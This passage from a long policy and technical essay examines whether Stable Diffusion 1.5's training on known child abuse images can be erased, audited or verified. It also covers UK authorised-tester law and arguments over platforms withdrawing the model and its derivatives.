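5. Finally, it penalises large changes to the weights. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much these two penalties count.

After enough training steps, the edited model responds to "a horse" much as the original responded to "an animal". George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, choose a different replacement for each caption so that less of the scene changes. To erase apples, for example, they redirect "a sliced apple on a wooden cutting board" to a caption about a sliced red fruit. Other methods calculate new values, without training, for the part of the network that connects captions to pictures. Deng and colleagues report erasing 50 concepts this way in two minutes.

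None of these calculations uses the training images that taught the model about horses. The calculations change how the model responds to certain captions, so they suppress the images' influence rather than remove it. If one photograph of a horse also taught the model what a particular rider looks like, erasing horses may not erase what it learned about the rider. Erasing horses also suppresses what the model learned from millions of harmless pictures. So even a perfect erasure would not show what a few hundred particular photographs had contributed.

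The term "unlearning" is used both for removing the influence of particular data and for stopping a model from producing a concept. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) first defines the gold standard as a model retrained without the unwanted data, then says that unlearning for image generators focuses on concept erasure, in which the model should produce noise or a safe alternative. A model retrained without some of its horse photographs would do neither, because it would still draw horses.

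Concept erasure may still do more to prevent new abusive images than removing the influence of known ones would, because a model can probably produce abusive images by combining concepts. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers has good reason to use concept erasure, but it should not claim that this removes the abuse images' influence.

### Overlap with neighbouring concepts

Erasing a concept thoroughly tends to damage related ones. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that this is unavoidable when the model's representations of the concepts overlap. They estimated the overlap from activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a caption. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the estimated share of a concept's activation region that also belongs to related concepts was 0.89 for dogs, whose related concepts include puppies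 and labradors, and 0.27 for castles.

They also proved a lower limit on the damage, which can be written as

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1 - r)}{K}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average change in the model's activations for other concepts, $\kappa$ is the overlap, $r$ is the highest probability that any caption still produces the erased concept, and $K$ is how sensitive the model's output is to changes in activations. With complete erasure, $r$ is 0, so the damage to other concepts is at least $\kappa / K$ and can be zero only if there is no overlap.

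Wang and colleagues then tested 13 erasure methods on dogs, cats, horses, bears and castles. No method both erased more than 90% of the target and kept more than 80% of the original model's ability to draw neighbouring concepts. The most aggressive method, STEREO, erased 99.8% of the target but kept only 18% of that ability. It kept 32% for neighbouring buildings after erasing castles, but under 2% for the neighbours of dogs after erasing dogs. SEOT, a gentler method, kept 85%, but related captions that did not name the target still produced it about a quarter of the time.

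The proof depends on assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves, which the researchers checked only in limited tests, and they did not study harmful content. Still, an abusive image combines things that a model also needs for ordinary pictures of children and of adults, so substantial overlap seems likely. If so, thorough erasure would worsen the model's pictures of children, unclothed adults, or both. That loss of quality is easier to justify here than it is for dogs, and many developers would be right to accept it.

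### Does erasure last?

An erased concept can come back when somebody changes the model again. George and colleagues studied what happens when developers remove one concept after another from a model, as they would if requests kept arriving. They list "forgetting reversal", in which erased concepts return, among the known failures of repeated unlearning. Most earlier methods broke down after three to five removals, usually because the model could no longer draw related subjects. The researchers' own method stayed stable for 10 removals.

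Further training by users could also bring back erased concepts. Wang and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Gao and colleagues for preventing this, which suggests that researchers regard it as a real problem. Creţu and colleagues found that even filtering before training gave little protection once somebody changed the weights. Erasure after training will probably be no more durable, since it leaves much of what the model learned in place and is designed to keep the weights close to their old values.

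People have also recovered erased concepts deliberately, so Miksa and colleagues test their method against such attempts. A company can limit these risks by keeping a model's weights private, but it loses that control once it publishes them.

### Does further training wash the influence out?

Many models derived from Stable Diffusion have been trained much further since they were copied. In a very simple model, further training without the deleted data would gradually remove that data's influence. Suppose a model's single weight is 5 after training on 2, 4 and 9, and training continues on 2 and 4 alone. Each step moves the weight towards 3. With a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches about 3.27 after 100 steps, and the influence of the 9 has nearly gone.

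An image generator differs because training it on more pictures changes only some of what it has learned. Training on landscapes corrects the model's predictions for landscapes, but it may barely change its predictions for a memorised face. In both experiments with celebrity portraits, further training on all the other faces left the similarity to the unwanted face essentially unchanged, at 0.87 after 60 steps in one and 0.89 after 40 steps in the other.

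These were short runs, and longer ones can have more effect. In Alberti and colleagues' T-shirt experiment, 300 steps of further training on digits reduced how often the model drew the T-shirt from 0.74% to 0.04%. But the score for how unlikely the T-shirt was under the model rose only from 1.00 to 1.19, far below the retrained model's 6.17, so the model still retained most of what it had learned about the T-shirt. A derived model that never produces a certain photograph in ordinary use may retain it in the same way.

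The effect of pictures that the model did not memorise may fade more easily. If training used an abuse image only once, in the first stage of version 1.5, about 1.3 million updates on other pictures followed before release. The image's effect may have been tiny by then, though nobody has measured it. An image that passed all the filters is more worrying, because training kept using it until the end.

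Most makers of derived models train on much smaller collections, often of a single style or subject, so they have little reason to expect that this training removed any specific thing the original model had learned. Further training can also make a model more dangerous. Offenders, for example, preferred versions that had been trained on explicit pictures.

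## Can anyone verify that a model no longer carries the influence?

Nobody can currently verify that a model like Stable Diffusion 1.5 is free of the abuse images' influence. A test can sometimes show that influence remains, for example if the model reproduces a known photograph, but no test of a finished model can rule it out. The developer of a new model can offer much better evidence by keeping training records that outsiders can check.

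### The missing comparison

Measuring the abuse images' influence requires a model trained without them, and none exists for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The usual definitions of machine unlearning have the same problem because they also refer to a retrained model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls such definitions "generally not auditable" and proposes testing whether a model's outputs are statistically independent of what the developer wanted to remove. An auditor could check this without a retrained model, but only on a sample of outputs.

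Even with a retrained model, the comparison would take a lot of work. Suppose the original model produces a certain kind of image twice in 10,000 attempts and the retrained one once. An auditor would need about 235,000 images from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor would have to repeat this with several models of each kind to average out chance differences between them. A developer who had paid to retrain a model without the abuse images would also have little reason to keep using the old one.

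Auditors have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the model's outputs, its errors on particular images, its weights or the records of its training.

### Testing what the model generates

The simplest test is to generate many images and look for abusive ones. If each image independently has a probability $p$ of being abusive, the chance that $N$ images are all clean is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

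$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 10,000 clean images, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is therefore about 0.03%. At that rate, a service that produces a million images a day could still produce up to 300 abusive ones a day. To reduce the bound to one a day, testers would need three million clean images.

The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every abusive image. If their detector finds only a share $s$ of them, the bound rises to $3/(sN)$. A detector that finds 80% would raise the 300 a day to 375.

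A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to the mix of prompts that the testers used. Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from a person who wants abusive images, and the model always complies. A test with 10,000 ordinary requests has less than a 10% chance of including one of these, but a service that handles a million requests a day would receive about ten. Testers can write difficult prompts on purpose, but the result then covers only prompts like those. Nobody can try every possible prompt, a point that Creţu and colleagues also make about showing that a model is safe. If the developer has published the weights, users can change them, and the test is weak evidence about the changed model.

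The absence of abusive outputs is very weak evidence about what a model's weights retain, since a model can retain a picture that it almost never generates, as in Alberti and colleagues' T-shirt experiment. An abusive output is equally hard to interpret, because the model may have produced it by combining concepts it learned separately.

A near-exact copy of a known abuse image would be strong evidence that the model had memorised the image, because a model is very unlikely to produce the same photograph by combining concepts. Testers with legal permission could look for copies by comparing the fingerprints of generated images with the lists that child protection organisations keep, so that a person would need to look only at the matches. Even if they found none, the model might still contain memorised images, since Sharma and Martiniani recovered memorised images that ordinary use rarely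 produces.

### Testing for a particular training image

*Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether a particular image was in a model's training data. For a diffusion model, a simple version works as follows:

1. The auditor adds random noise to the image and has the model predict the noise.
2. The auditor measures the model's error, then repeats this with other noise and averages the results.
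3. If the average error is below a chosen threshold, the auditor concludes that the image was probably in the training data.

This works to some extent because training reduces a model's error on the images it uses. But a plain blue sky has a low error whether or not the model has seen it. Better tests therefore ask how surprising the score is for that particular image. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use a version of a test called LiRA, which calculates the ratio

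$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{trained on } x)}{p(s \mid \text{not trained on } x)}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $s$ is the model's score on it, and $p$ is how probable that score would be if the model had or had not trained on the image. To estimate the two probabilities, the auditor trains many models, some with the image and some without, and fits a bell curve to each group's scores. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the model trained on the image. For Stable Diffusion, each extra model would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at 2022 prices, so auditors have to use cruder tests.

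These tests can flag an image that the model wasn't trained on or miss one that it was. Suppose a test flags 10% of training images and 1% of other images. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an image was used, a positive result raises this to 91%. A negative result lowers it only to 48%, because the test misses most training images.

A negative result would mean little unless the test caught nearly all training images. Existing tests seem far from that for large image generators. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* tried several on Stable Diffusion and concluded in 2023 that telling whether an image was in the training data remained a significant challenge. It also found that earlier evaluation methods did not fully show how well such tests worked.

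Averaging over many images makes a test more sensitive because some random variation cancels out. If training lowers an image's score by a tenth of the usual variation between images, an auditor can learn almost nothing from a single score. The average over the roughly 980 known abuse images in LAION's English subset would be about three standard errors lower, which is a clear result. But training probably used only a fifth to a quarter of those images, which would shrink the difference to less than one standard error. The auditor would also need similar abuse images that were never in LAION-5B, because a difference in picture quality alone could change the scores.

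Every version of this test requires the image itself, as SISS and ReTrack do, so only an organisation that is legally allowed to hold abuse images could run it.

The result would not measure influence either, because a model may have trained on an image only once, early on, with almost no lasting effect. A developer can also edit a model so that its error on an image becomes unusually high, as SISS did with the T-shirt. The model would then pass the test but still differ from one retrained without the image.

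People can also add secret marks to their own pictures before a company trains on them, and later check whether the model responds to the marks. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest company can cheat this test. The test couldn't help with LAION-5B, because nobody had marked the abuse images in advance.

### Auditing an unlearning method

Auditors can learn more if they can run the developer's whole procedure themselves. Sarmasarkar and colleagues designed an audit for claims of certified unlearning. Such a claim gives values for the limits $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ described earlier. If $\delta$ is zero, then a person who sees one model and has to guess whether it is unlearned or retrained can be right at most this often:

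$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 52.5%, barely better than chance. With $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 73%, and with $\varepsilon = 5$ it is over 99%. An auditor who guesses correctly more often than the limit shows that the claim is false.

In each run of the audit, the auditor chooses a random half of some candidate batches of data. The program trains a model on the ordinary data and the chosen batches, but not the others, then unlearns the chosen batches. The auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which candidate batches it was trained on, skipping the doubtful ones. If the unlearning was perfect, about half the guesses will be right. The auditor repeats this many times and converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. Guessing many batches at once lets the auditor detect very large values of $\varepsilon$,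 which is impossible when guessing only one.

In the audit, methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small lower bounds, consistent with the guarantee. Methods without one often had bounds above 50 or 60, which by this definition is practically no protection. These methods included equivalents of naive deletion and NegGrad, the two simple methods that had also failed on celebrity portraits.

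This audit is a good way to expose bad unlearning methods, but it can't prove that a method works. A small lower bound may mean that the method is sound or that the auditor guessed badly. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested it on small photographs and passages of Shakespeare, not on image generators. Auditing Stable Diffusion this way would require training it again for every run, and twenty runs would cost about $12 million at 2022 prices. The result would also describe the unlearning method in general rather than the copy of the model that people already have.

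### Can the weights themselves prove anything?

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model's weights cannot prove unlearning, because training can produce the same weights with or without the deleted data.

The single-weight example from earlier shows why. Training on 2, 4 and 9 gives a weight of 5, and so does training on 4, 5 and 6, because the average is the same. If the program uses all three numbers at each step, the gradients are the same too, so the weight follows an identical path. Someone who trained on the 9 could claim to have used only 4, 5 and 6, and nobody could disprove this from the final weight or any earlier one.

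Image generators also learn from the average gradient of a batch, so two different batches can produce almost the same update. Thudi and colleagues call deliberately exploiting this "forging". A developer keeps a training log of saved weights and the batches used between them. To hide an unwanted picture, the developer looks for harmless batches that would have produced nearly the same updates as the batches containing it. The developer then replaces the original batches in the log with the harmless ones, without changing any weights.

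An auditor who reruns the logged steps will get almost the same weights as those in the log. Small differences don't prove fraud, because different computer chips round numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues prove that replacement batches producing nearly the same weights exist under realistic assumptions for standard batch training, and report finding them in experiments with common models and datasets.

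Forging the training log would probably be easier for an image generator like Stable Diffusion, because one picture contributes so little to a batch of 2,048. By the earlier estimate, training version 1.5 used known abuse images about 1,300 times in 1.54 million steps, so a dishonest developer would have to alter fewer than one log entry in a thousand.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether a developer used a particular procedure, which others can inspect. They say this also applies to certified unlearning, where an auditor would still have to check that the developer ran the certified method.

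Their argument limits what anyone can prove, but it doesn't show that the images had no influence. If the developer trained on 2, 4 and 9, removing the 9 would have changed the weight from 5 to 3, even though training on 4, 5 and 6 could also have produced 5. The argument is also no defence for a developer whose model reproduces a victim's photograph, because the photograph can be recovered from the weights whatever data produced them.

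### Records that are harder to forge

A developer can make forging much harder by committing to the data before training. The developer calculates a fingerprint of every file and publishes a single fingerprint of the whole list, which would change if anyone later altered an entry. The auditor then chooses a random order for the pictures in training. Forging depends on choosing convenient batches, and Thudi and colleagues did not restrict the order of the data in their analysis, so a fixed order should remove much of the forger's freedom. The developer would also have to commit to the saved weights as training proceeds, to prevent later changes.

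The cost of such a log depends mostly on how often the developer saves the weights. The part of Stable Diffusion that removes noise has about 860 million weights, which take up 3.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Saving them after every step of version 1.5's training would have taken about 5.3 million gigabytes. Saving them every 1,000 steps would have taken about 5,300, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. (An exact rerun also needs some temporary numbers that the training program keeps, which could roughly triple these figures.)

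An auditor would need 150,000 chip-hours to rerun all of version 1.5's training. Rerunning a random 1% would take 1,500 chip-hours and cost about $6,000 at $4 per chip-hour. This check would probably expose a developer who had invented large parts of the training log, but it could easily miss a few altered steps.

Hardware attestation lets an auditor check a training run without repeating it. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a record of the program it ran, the data it used, and the weights it produced. This adds fairly little computation, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. The developer also needs suitable chips from the start of training.

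A cryptographic proof requires less trust, because it would let anyone check that certain weights came from running a certain program on the committed data, without repeating the training or seeing the pictures. Thudi and colleagues suggest this kind of verifiable computation as a promising direction. But producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself, which rules it out for now for a run of 1.5 million steps with 2,048 pictures per step.

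Any of these records would show which files a developer used, and a child protection organisation could then compare the files' fingerprints with its lists. It could repeat the comparison whenever the lists grow, which is useful because new abuse images keep coming to light after training. A comparison of exact fingerprints would still miss altered copies. The record would also have to cover the text encoder and any other part the developer took from an older model.

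A published commitment and a log with occasional saved weights seem practical for new models, and developers who claim to train on clean data should provide them. It is too late for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because if its developers produced a log now, nobody could tell whether they had written it during training in 2022 or forged it since. They could still hand over the files they downloaded, which might confirm that the model trained on abuse images. Finding no matches would be less convincing, because an outsider could not confirm that the files were complete.

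### Audits of erased concepts

Developers who erase a concept from a model usually judge the result by the model's outputs. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the network itself. They used an audit developed by Sharma and colleagues in 2024, which does not rely on captions and measures how well the network can still reconstruct the erased concept. They tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 after using several methods to erase golf balls, and found that the network kept the visual features of a golf ball, even when the method was designed to resist deliberate attempts to bring a concept back. The problem got worse as more concepts were erased.

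The researchers attribute this to where the methods act. Most change the text encoder or the weights that connect captions to pictures. Those connecting weights make up only 2.23% of the denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL. The model no longer links the words to a golf ball, but the rest of the network can still draw one.

Deng and colleagues then built an erasure method that also edits other parts of the network. They report that it improved audit scores by a factor of 3.84 over the best earlier method. But the method uses signals from the same kind of audit during erasure, so a good score is weaker evidence than it would be for a method developed independently, and a different audit might still find the concept.

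These audits also can't show whether a model learned something from particular images or inferred it from others. A model retrained without any images of golf balls might still reconstruct one fairly well from what it had learned about other balls. A similar audit for abusive content could show that a model could still produce it, but not that the images in LAION-5B were responsible.

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that erasing concepts from a model leaves traces in its weights. Someone who also has the original model can use these traces to identify the erased concepts and estimate their number. The traces could help an auditor confirm that a developer had tried to erase something, though not that the attempt had worked. They could also put victims at risk. If a developer erased the names of abuse victims from a published model, offenders might be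 able to use the traces to learn which names to look for.

### Who may lawfully run the tests?

Most researchers cannot lawfully test whether a model produces CSAM, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), existing UK law also blocks companies from testing their own models for this or exposes them to significant legal risk, so they cannot tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix works.

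In November 2025 the government proposed a scheme of authorised testers, as an amendment to what is now the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Ministers would be able to choose AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as testers, according to the press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Anyone authorised by the Secretary of State would have a legal defence to certain offences when testing whether somebody made or adapted a model to produce prohibited material, or whether it can be used to do so. Prohibited material includes CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent.

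According to the memorandum, the government could attach conditions to a tester's authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to cover its own costs. Regulations could also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that a group will work on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal images and supporting researchers who may find the testing distressing.

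The Act became law on 29 April 2026 (Kingsley Napley, 2026), but it did not immediately authorise anyone to start testing. The Secretary of State must first make regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft, and then authorise particular testers. In May, the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) described the defence as a power to permit organisations to possess, for purposes such as testing, models made for producing CSAM. It did not name any organisation that had received permission.

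The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying such models. The sections on this offence were not yet in force in the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* as it stood in late August. They contain separate defences for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for Ofcom, the communications regulator, in its online safety work. These defences apply to the new offence. The broader testing defence matters because a tester whose model produced an abusive image would also need protection from the older laws against making such images.

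The government designed the scheme to find out what models can do, and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* says that testers would assess models before release. This doesn't require testers to check whether particular training images influenced a model. But authorised testers could also examine older models that people still use. If the Internet Watch Foundation became a tester, it could generate images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compare them with its list of known abuse images. A match would show that the model could still reproduce a real victim's photograph, which would be a strong reason to stop distributing it.

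## Should models trained on the original data be withdrawn?

Platforms that host AI models have good reason to stop offering Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an ordinary download, mainly because offenders use it to make new abuse images. The developers' use of real victims' images in training is a further reason. But withdrawing models on that basis alone would be a poor rule, because it would remove some harmless models and leave some dangerous ones available. Withdrawal has achieved little so far. Runway, which released the model, deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but two years later the platform still hosted at least one copy uploaded by someone else.

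### What Thiel and Thorn proposed

Thiel's 2023 report recommended deprecating any model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added protections (declaring it obsolete and ending support) and stopping its distribution "where feasible", according to Courthouse News' *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse*. The report also advised most people with training sets made from LAION-5B to delete them or get help cleaning them, and it recommended more carefully sourced data for publicly released models.

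Thorn's 2024 case study, *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, proposes a stricter approach. Thorn wants hosting platforms to do their best to remove models trained with CSAM, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its derivatives, and to replace them only with versions rebuilt without that material. It suggested adding this to Partnership on AI's voluntary framework for synthetic media, so no platform has to comply.

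Thiel's proposal would let a platform keep a model based on version 1.5 if its maker had added safety measures, but Thorn's would require the platform to remove it anyway, because safety measures do not change the data the parent model was trained on.

Taken literally, Thorn's wording would probably also cover Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, because both use text encoders that LAION trained on the uncleaned English subset. Thorn was most likely thinking of version 1.5 and the models derived from it, but a platform that adopted the rule would have to decide which models it covers.

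Elsewhere, Thorn has accepted measures short of retraining. In April 2024, ten AI companies, including Stability AI and the model-sharing platform Civitai, signed child safety commitments that Thorn had helped to write. In *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, Portnoff (2024) assessed Civitai for Thorn and found that it had not yet dealt with all its copies and derivatives of version 1.5. To meet its commitments, Civitai had to add protections to these models or remove them, but the models did not have to be retrained.

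### Two separate grounds

Thorn argues for withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 because images of real victims helped shape its weights and because people can use it to produce abuse images. Thorn reports that several large technology companies and child safety advocates agree that platforms should at least suspend models that can produce abuse images until somebody adds protections. Thiel combined these reasons when he called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that can still produce abuse images, as reported in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

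Version 1.5 very probably meets both descriptions, so it is easy to treat them as one. Other models show the difference:

| Model | Trained on known abuse images? | Able to produce abuse images? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 as released | Very probably | Yes |
| A new model trained on Re-LAION-5B-research, with no reused parts | No, except for missed copies | Probably |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 after concept erasure, run only on a company's servers | Very probably | Much less easily |
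| A new model trained on screened pictures that show no people | No | Very unlikely |

The new model trained on Re-LAION-5B-research would satisfy Thorn's demand for a rebuild. However, it would still learn about children and about adult sexual content, and could probably combine them. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* reports that, in the experiment by Creţu and colleagues, even removing pictures of children in general gave only limited protection. A platform that looked only at training history could therefore replace one dangerous model with another.

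If its protections work, the company with the edited version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has little reason to withdraw the model under the capability argument. It still has a reason under the training history argument, because erasing a concept leaves the images' influence in the weights. The same would apply to a derivative of version 1.5 adapted to repair old landscape photographs.

The two grounds also need different evidence: training records for the first, and tests of what the model can produce for the second.

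### Have the abuse images shaped every picture?

Thorn argues that training on abuse images matters even when somebody uses the model for something innocent. The images change the model's weights, so everything it generates "has also been shaped accordingly". Thorn says the images show "some of the worst moments of a child's life" and objects to anyone using them to make other pictures, even unrelated ones.

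The first step of this argument is correct, because removing even one picture changes the weights slightly. Given the same random noise and caption, the two models would produce at least slightly different landscapes.

But the same is true of every other picture in the training data, and of things with no moral importance, such as the order in which the program used the pictures. Such accidents probably change a landscape much more than the abuse images do, and influence, as defined earlier, averages out these accidents. By that measure, the abuse images' effect on an ordinary landscape is probably close to zero, since training used a known abuse image only about once in every 2.4 million pictures.

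Thorn is right that the exact pixels would have been different, but that does not mean the landscape contains anything the model learned about a victim. Someone who generates the landscape sees nothing of her, reveals nothing about her and makes her photographs no easier to find. If a further harm must leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been, her photographs' tiny statistical contribution to the image does not harm her further.

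A defender of Thorn's position could answer that people can be wronged without being left worse off. If a novelist studied a stranger's stolen diary to learn how people write about grief, the diarist could reasonably object even if nobody could find any trace of the diary in the novel. A victim could likewise object to anyone building a product with a record of her abuse, however little the record contributed.

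This is a good objection to the training itself, even if, as Thorn accepts, the developers included the images unintentionally. It is less clear that every later use of the model repeats the wrong, since people who read the novel do not seem to wrong the diarist. But if the publisher learned about the diary and could cheaply replace the novel with an equally good one written without it, it would have some reason to do so. Thorn asks roughly this of model developers, and a company that sells image generators can afford to retrain.

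An essay in Tech Policy Press compares generative AI to Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because an image generator would draw landscapes just as well without any abuse images. This makes it harder to say that the model's users benefit from the abuse. It also removes an excuse for keeping the images in the training data, since users lose nothing without them.

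Keeping a model available could cause two further harms, whether or not the abuse images contribute to the ordinary pictures it generates. A victim may suffer from knowing that companies and strangers are still using a model trained on images of her, and withdrawal could give her some relief. The model might also have memorised her photograph. Stable Diffusion probably cannot reproduce most of the abuse images it learned from, but nobody can rule out that it can reproduce a few. If it can, a platform that offers the weights is also offering a way to recover those photographs. This risk is a better reason for withdrawal than the claim that the abuse images contribute to every landscape the model generates.

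### How Runway removed the model

Thiel hoped mainstream platforms would withdraw version 1.5 after his report. "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download," he told O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. Stability AI replied that it hosted only filtered versions and had not released version 1.5. Hugging Face said it regularly worked with regulators and child safety groups to remove abusive material, and Civitai did not respond. Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months.

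In May 2024, a Californian group called CITED contacted Thorn about an essay that David Evan Harris and David Willner planned to write about the platforms that distributed version 1.5. Thorn later gave them an early copy of its case study. Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, then asked Runway why the model was still publicly available. Runway removed it days later, on 29 August, the day before LAION announced Re-LAION-5B.

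Runway told the Associated Press that this was a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News. In that explanation, Runway mentioned neither the training images nor what people did with the model. Hugging Face said it was not the one that removed the model. Thorn thinks Runway probably acted because Harris had contacted it, though nobody has confirmed this. The timing supports Thorn's view, since Runway left the model up for eight months after the Stanford report, then deleted it within days of being asked about it.

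Thorn found no similar removal on GitHub or Civitai, either by the platforms or by the people who had uploaded the model there.

### Where the model is now

Runway's original page now returns an error, but another copy is easy to find. On Hugging Face's forum, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for help with the missing page, and a reply gave the location of a repository with the same content. In August 2026, Hugging Face still hosted a copy labeled on its model card as a mirror of Runway's deprecated version, unaffiliated with Runway.

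Another copy comes from Comfy Org, the organisation behind a popular program for running image models. Comfy Org says in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* that the copy's main file is identical to the one Runway uploaded. It acknowledges that the model is several generations old and says it is keeping it for "technical & accessibility reasons", such as testing older models. The file history in Comfy Org's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* shows that an account marked as Hugging Face staff submitted the weights in another format. Somebody at Hugging Face therefore clearly knew about the archive, although one employee's help does not amount to company policy.

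In September 2025, Hugging Face also still listed versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that large companies' projects had converted for particular devices or software. These included Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, for Apple devices, and OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov*, for Intel's toolkit. Derived models also remain in use. The August 2026 version of ComfyUI Wiki's *Stable Diffusion Models Family* describes version 1.5 as still common with models that users have trained further.

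Hugging Face blocked access to a remaining copy of LAION-5B after Thorn reported it, yet continued to host a model trained on part of that dataset. Treating the two differently is hard to justify if the aim is to prevent abuse, because people can use the model to generate new images, which they cannot do with the dataset's links.

### What the hosts' rules cover

Stability AI's *Stable Safety* promises strong filters on training data, but only for versions of Stable Diffusion that the company developed alone. Version 1.5 came from Runway, which worked with researchers in Munich and used computing power from Stability AI, so the promise does not cover it.

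Civitai described its rules to Thorn in 2024, and they may have changed since. Civitai prohibited people from using or uploading models to make abuse images of children, and it banned photorealistic pictures of children in general. Users could report a model that broke the rules, but they had to show that the model had produced the offending image, which is hard to do when the image may be illegal to possess. Portnoff notes that Thorn did not independently check any of Civitai's claims.

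On its own servers, Civitai screened users' requests and applied a form of concept erasure, but it did not require the same protections for models that people could download. It restricted some models to its servers. Doing the same with derivatives of version 1.5 would be sensible, since users could still generate ordinary pictures but could not download the weights and change them.

Civitai did not test new uploads or systematically check the models it already had, mainly because it lacked an automatic way to do so. It could have run each new model on isolated computers and screened the output, but it did not have enough hardware for the number of daily uploads. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a possible alternative, a method for assessing, without generating any images, how far somebody has specialised a model for harmful content. Avoiding image generation makes the method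 easier to use lawfully. It would help platforms find the most dangerous derivatives, but it would not show whether a general model such as version 1.5 had learned from abuse images in LAION-5B.

### Finding copies and derivatives

A platform can easily remove one page, but to remove version 1.5 completely it would also have to find renamed copies and derived models. In 2023, Portnoff told O'Brien and Hadero that platforms could fingerprint misused models in the same way as abuse images, though nobody was doing it yet. By 2024, Civitai said it kept a list of fingerprints of models it had removed and used it to block new uploads of them. It did not use the list to search the models already on its site.

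An exact fingerprint can match only identical copies of a model, as with images. Comfy Org offers one file identical to Runway's and another converted to a smaller number format. The two generate almost the same pictures, but their fingerprints would not match. Any further training would also change the fingerprint.

A platform could compare the weights themselves instead. One standard measure treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers and calculates

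$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\theta_{\text{parent}} \cdot \theta_{\text{child}}}{\|\theta_{\text{parent}}\|\,\|\theta_{\text{child}}\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two models' values for each weight and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the overall sizes of the two lists of weights. Identical models score 1, while models trained from different random starting weights usually score much closer to 0. If further training changes the weights by 5% of their overall size, the score cannot fall below 0.998. A platform could therefore recognise most derivatives of version 1.5 even if their makers had renamed them.

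Small add-on files are harder to trace to a parent model because they don't contain its weights. But their dimensions still show which family of models they fit, and many uploaders name the base model. Finding derivatives is therefore manageable for a platform that has decided to remove them.

### Would withdrawal reduce abuse?

Complete withdrawal is impossible because platforms can't delete a model from other people's computers. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told the Associated Press in 2023. But Thiel had asked for distribution to end only where feasible, to make the model harder to obtain, and platforms can still do that.

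How much harder depends on the easiest remaining source. If $c_i$ is the effort needed to get the model from source $i$, a person who knows all the sources faces a cost of

$$c = \min(c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_n)$$

Suppose getting the model takes one minute from one platform, two minutes from another and three hours from a private file-sharing group. If only the first platform removes it, the fastest route takes two minutes instead of one, but if both do, it takes three hours. Runway's removal was like the first case, because another copy was available on the same website. We can therefore infer very little from it about the effect of a joint withdrawal by the main platforms.

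A joint withdrawal is more realistic for models than for datasets of links. The Stanford Internet Observatory says such datasets are hard to clean or stop distributing because no central authority holds the images. Model files are easiest to find on a few large platforms, which could agree on a date and a common list of models to withdraw.

Even then, the effect would vary between users. Committed offenders already have copies of the models and can share them. In 2024, Thorn reported that photorealistic AI-generated images made up about 1% of the abuse files in the offender communities it sampled. Of the AI-generated images there, 82.8% looked photorealistic, up from 66% a year earlier. Three hours of extra effort would probably not stop many people in those communities.

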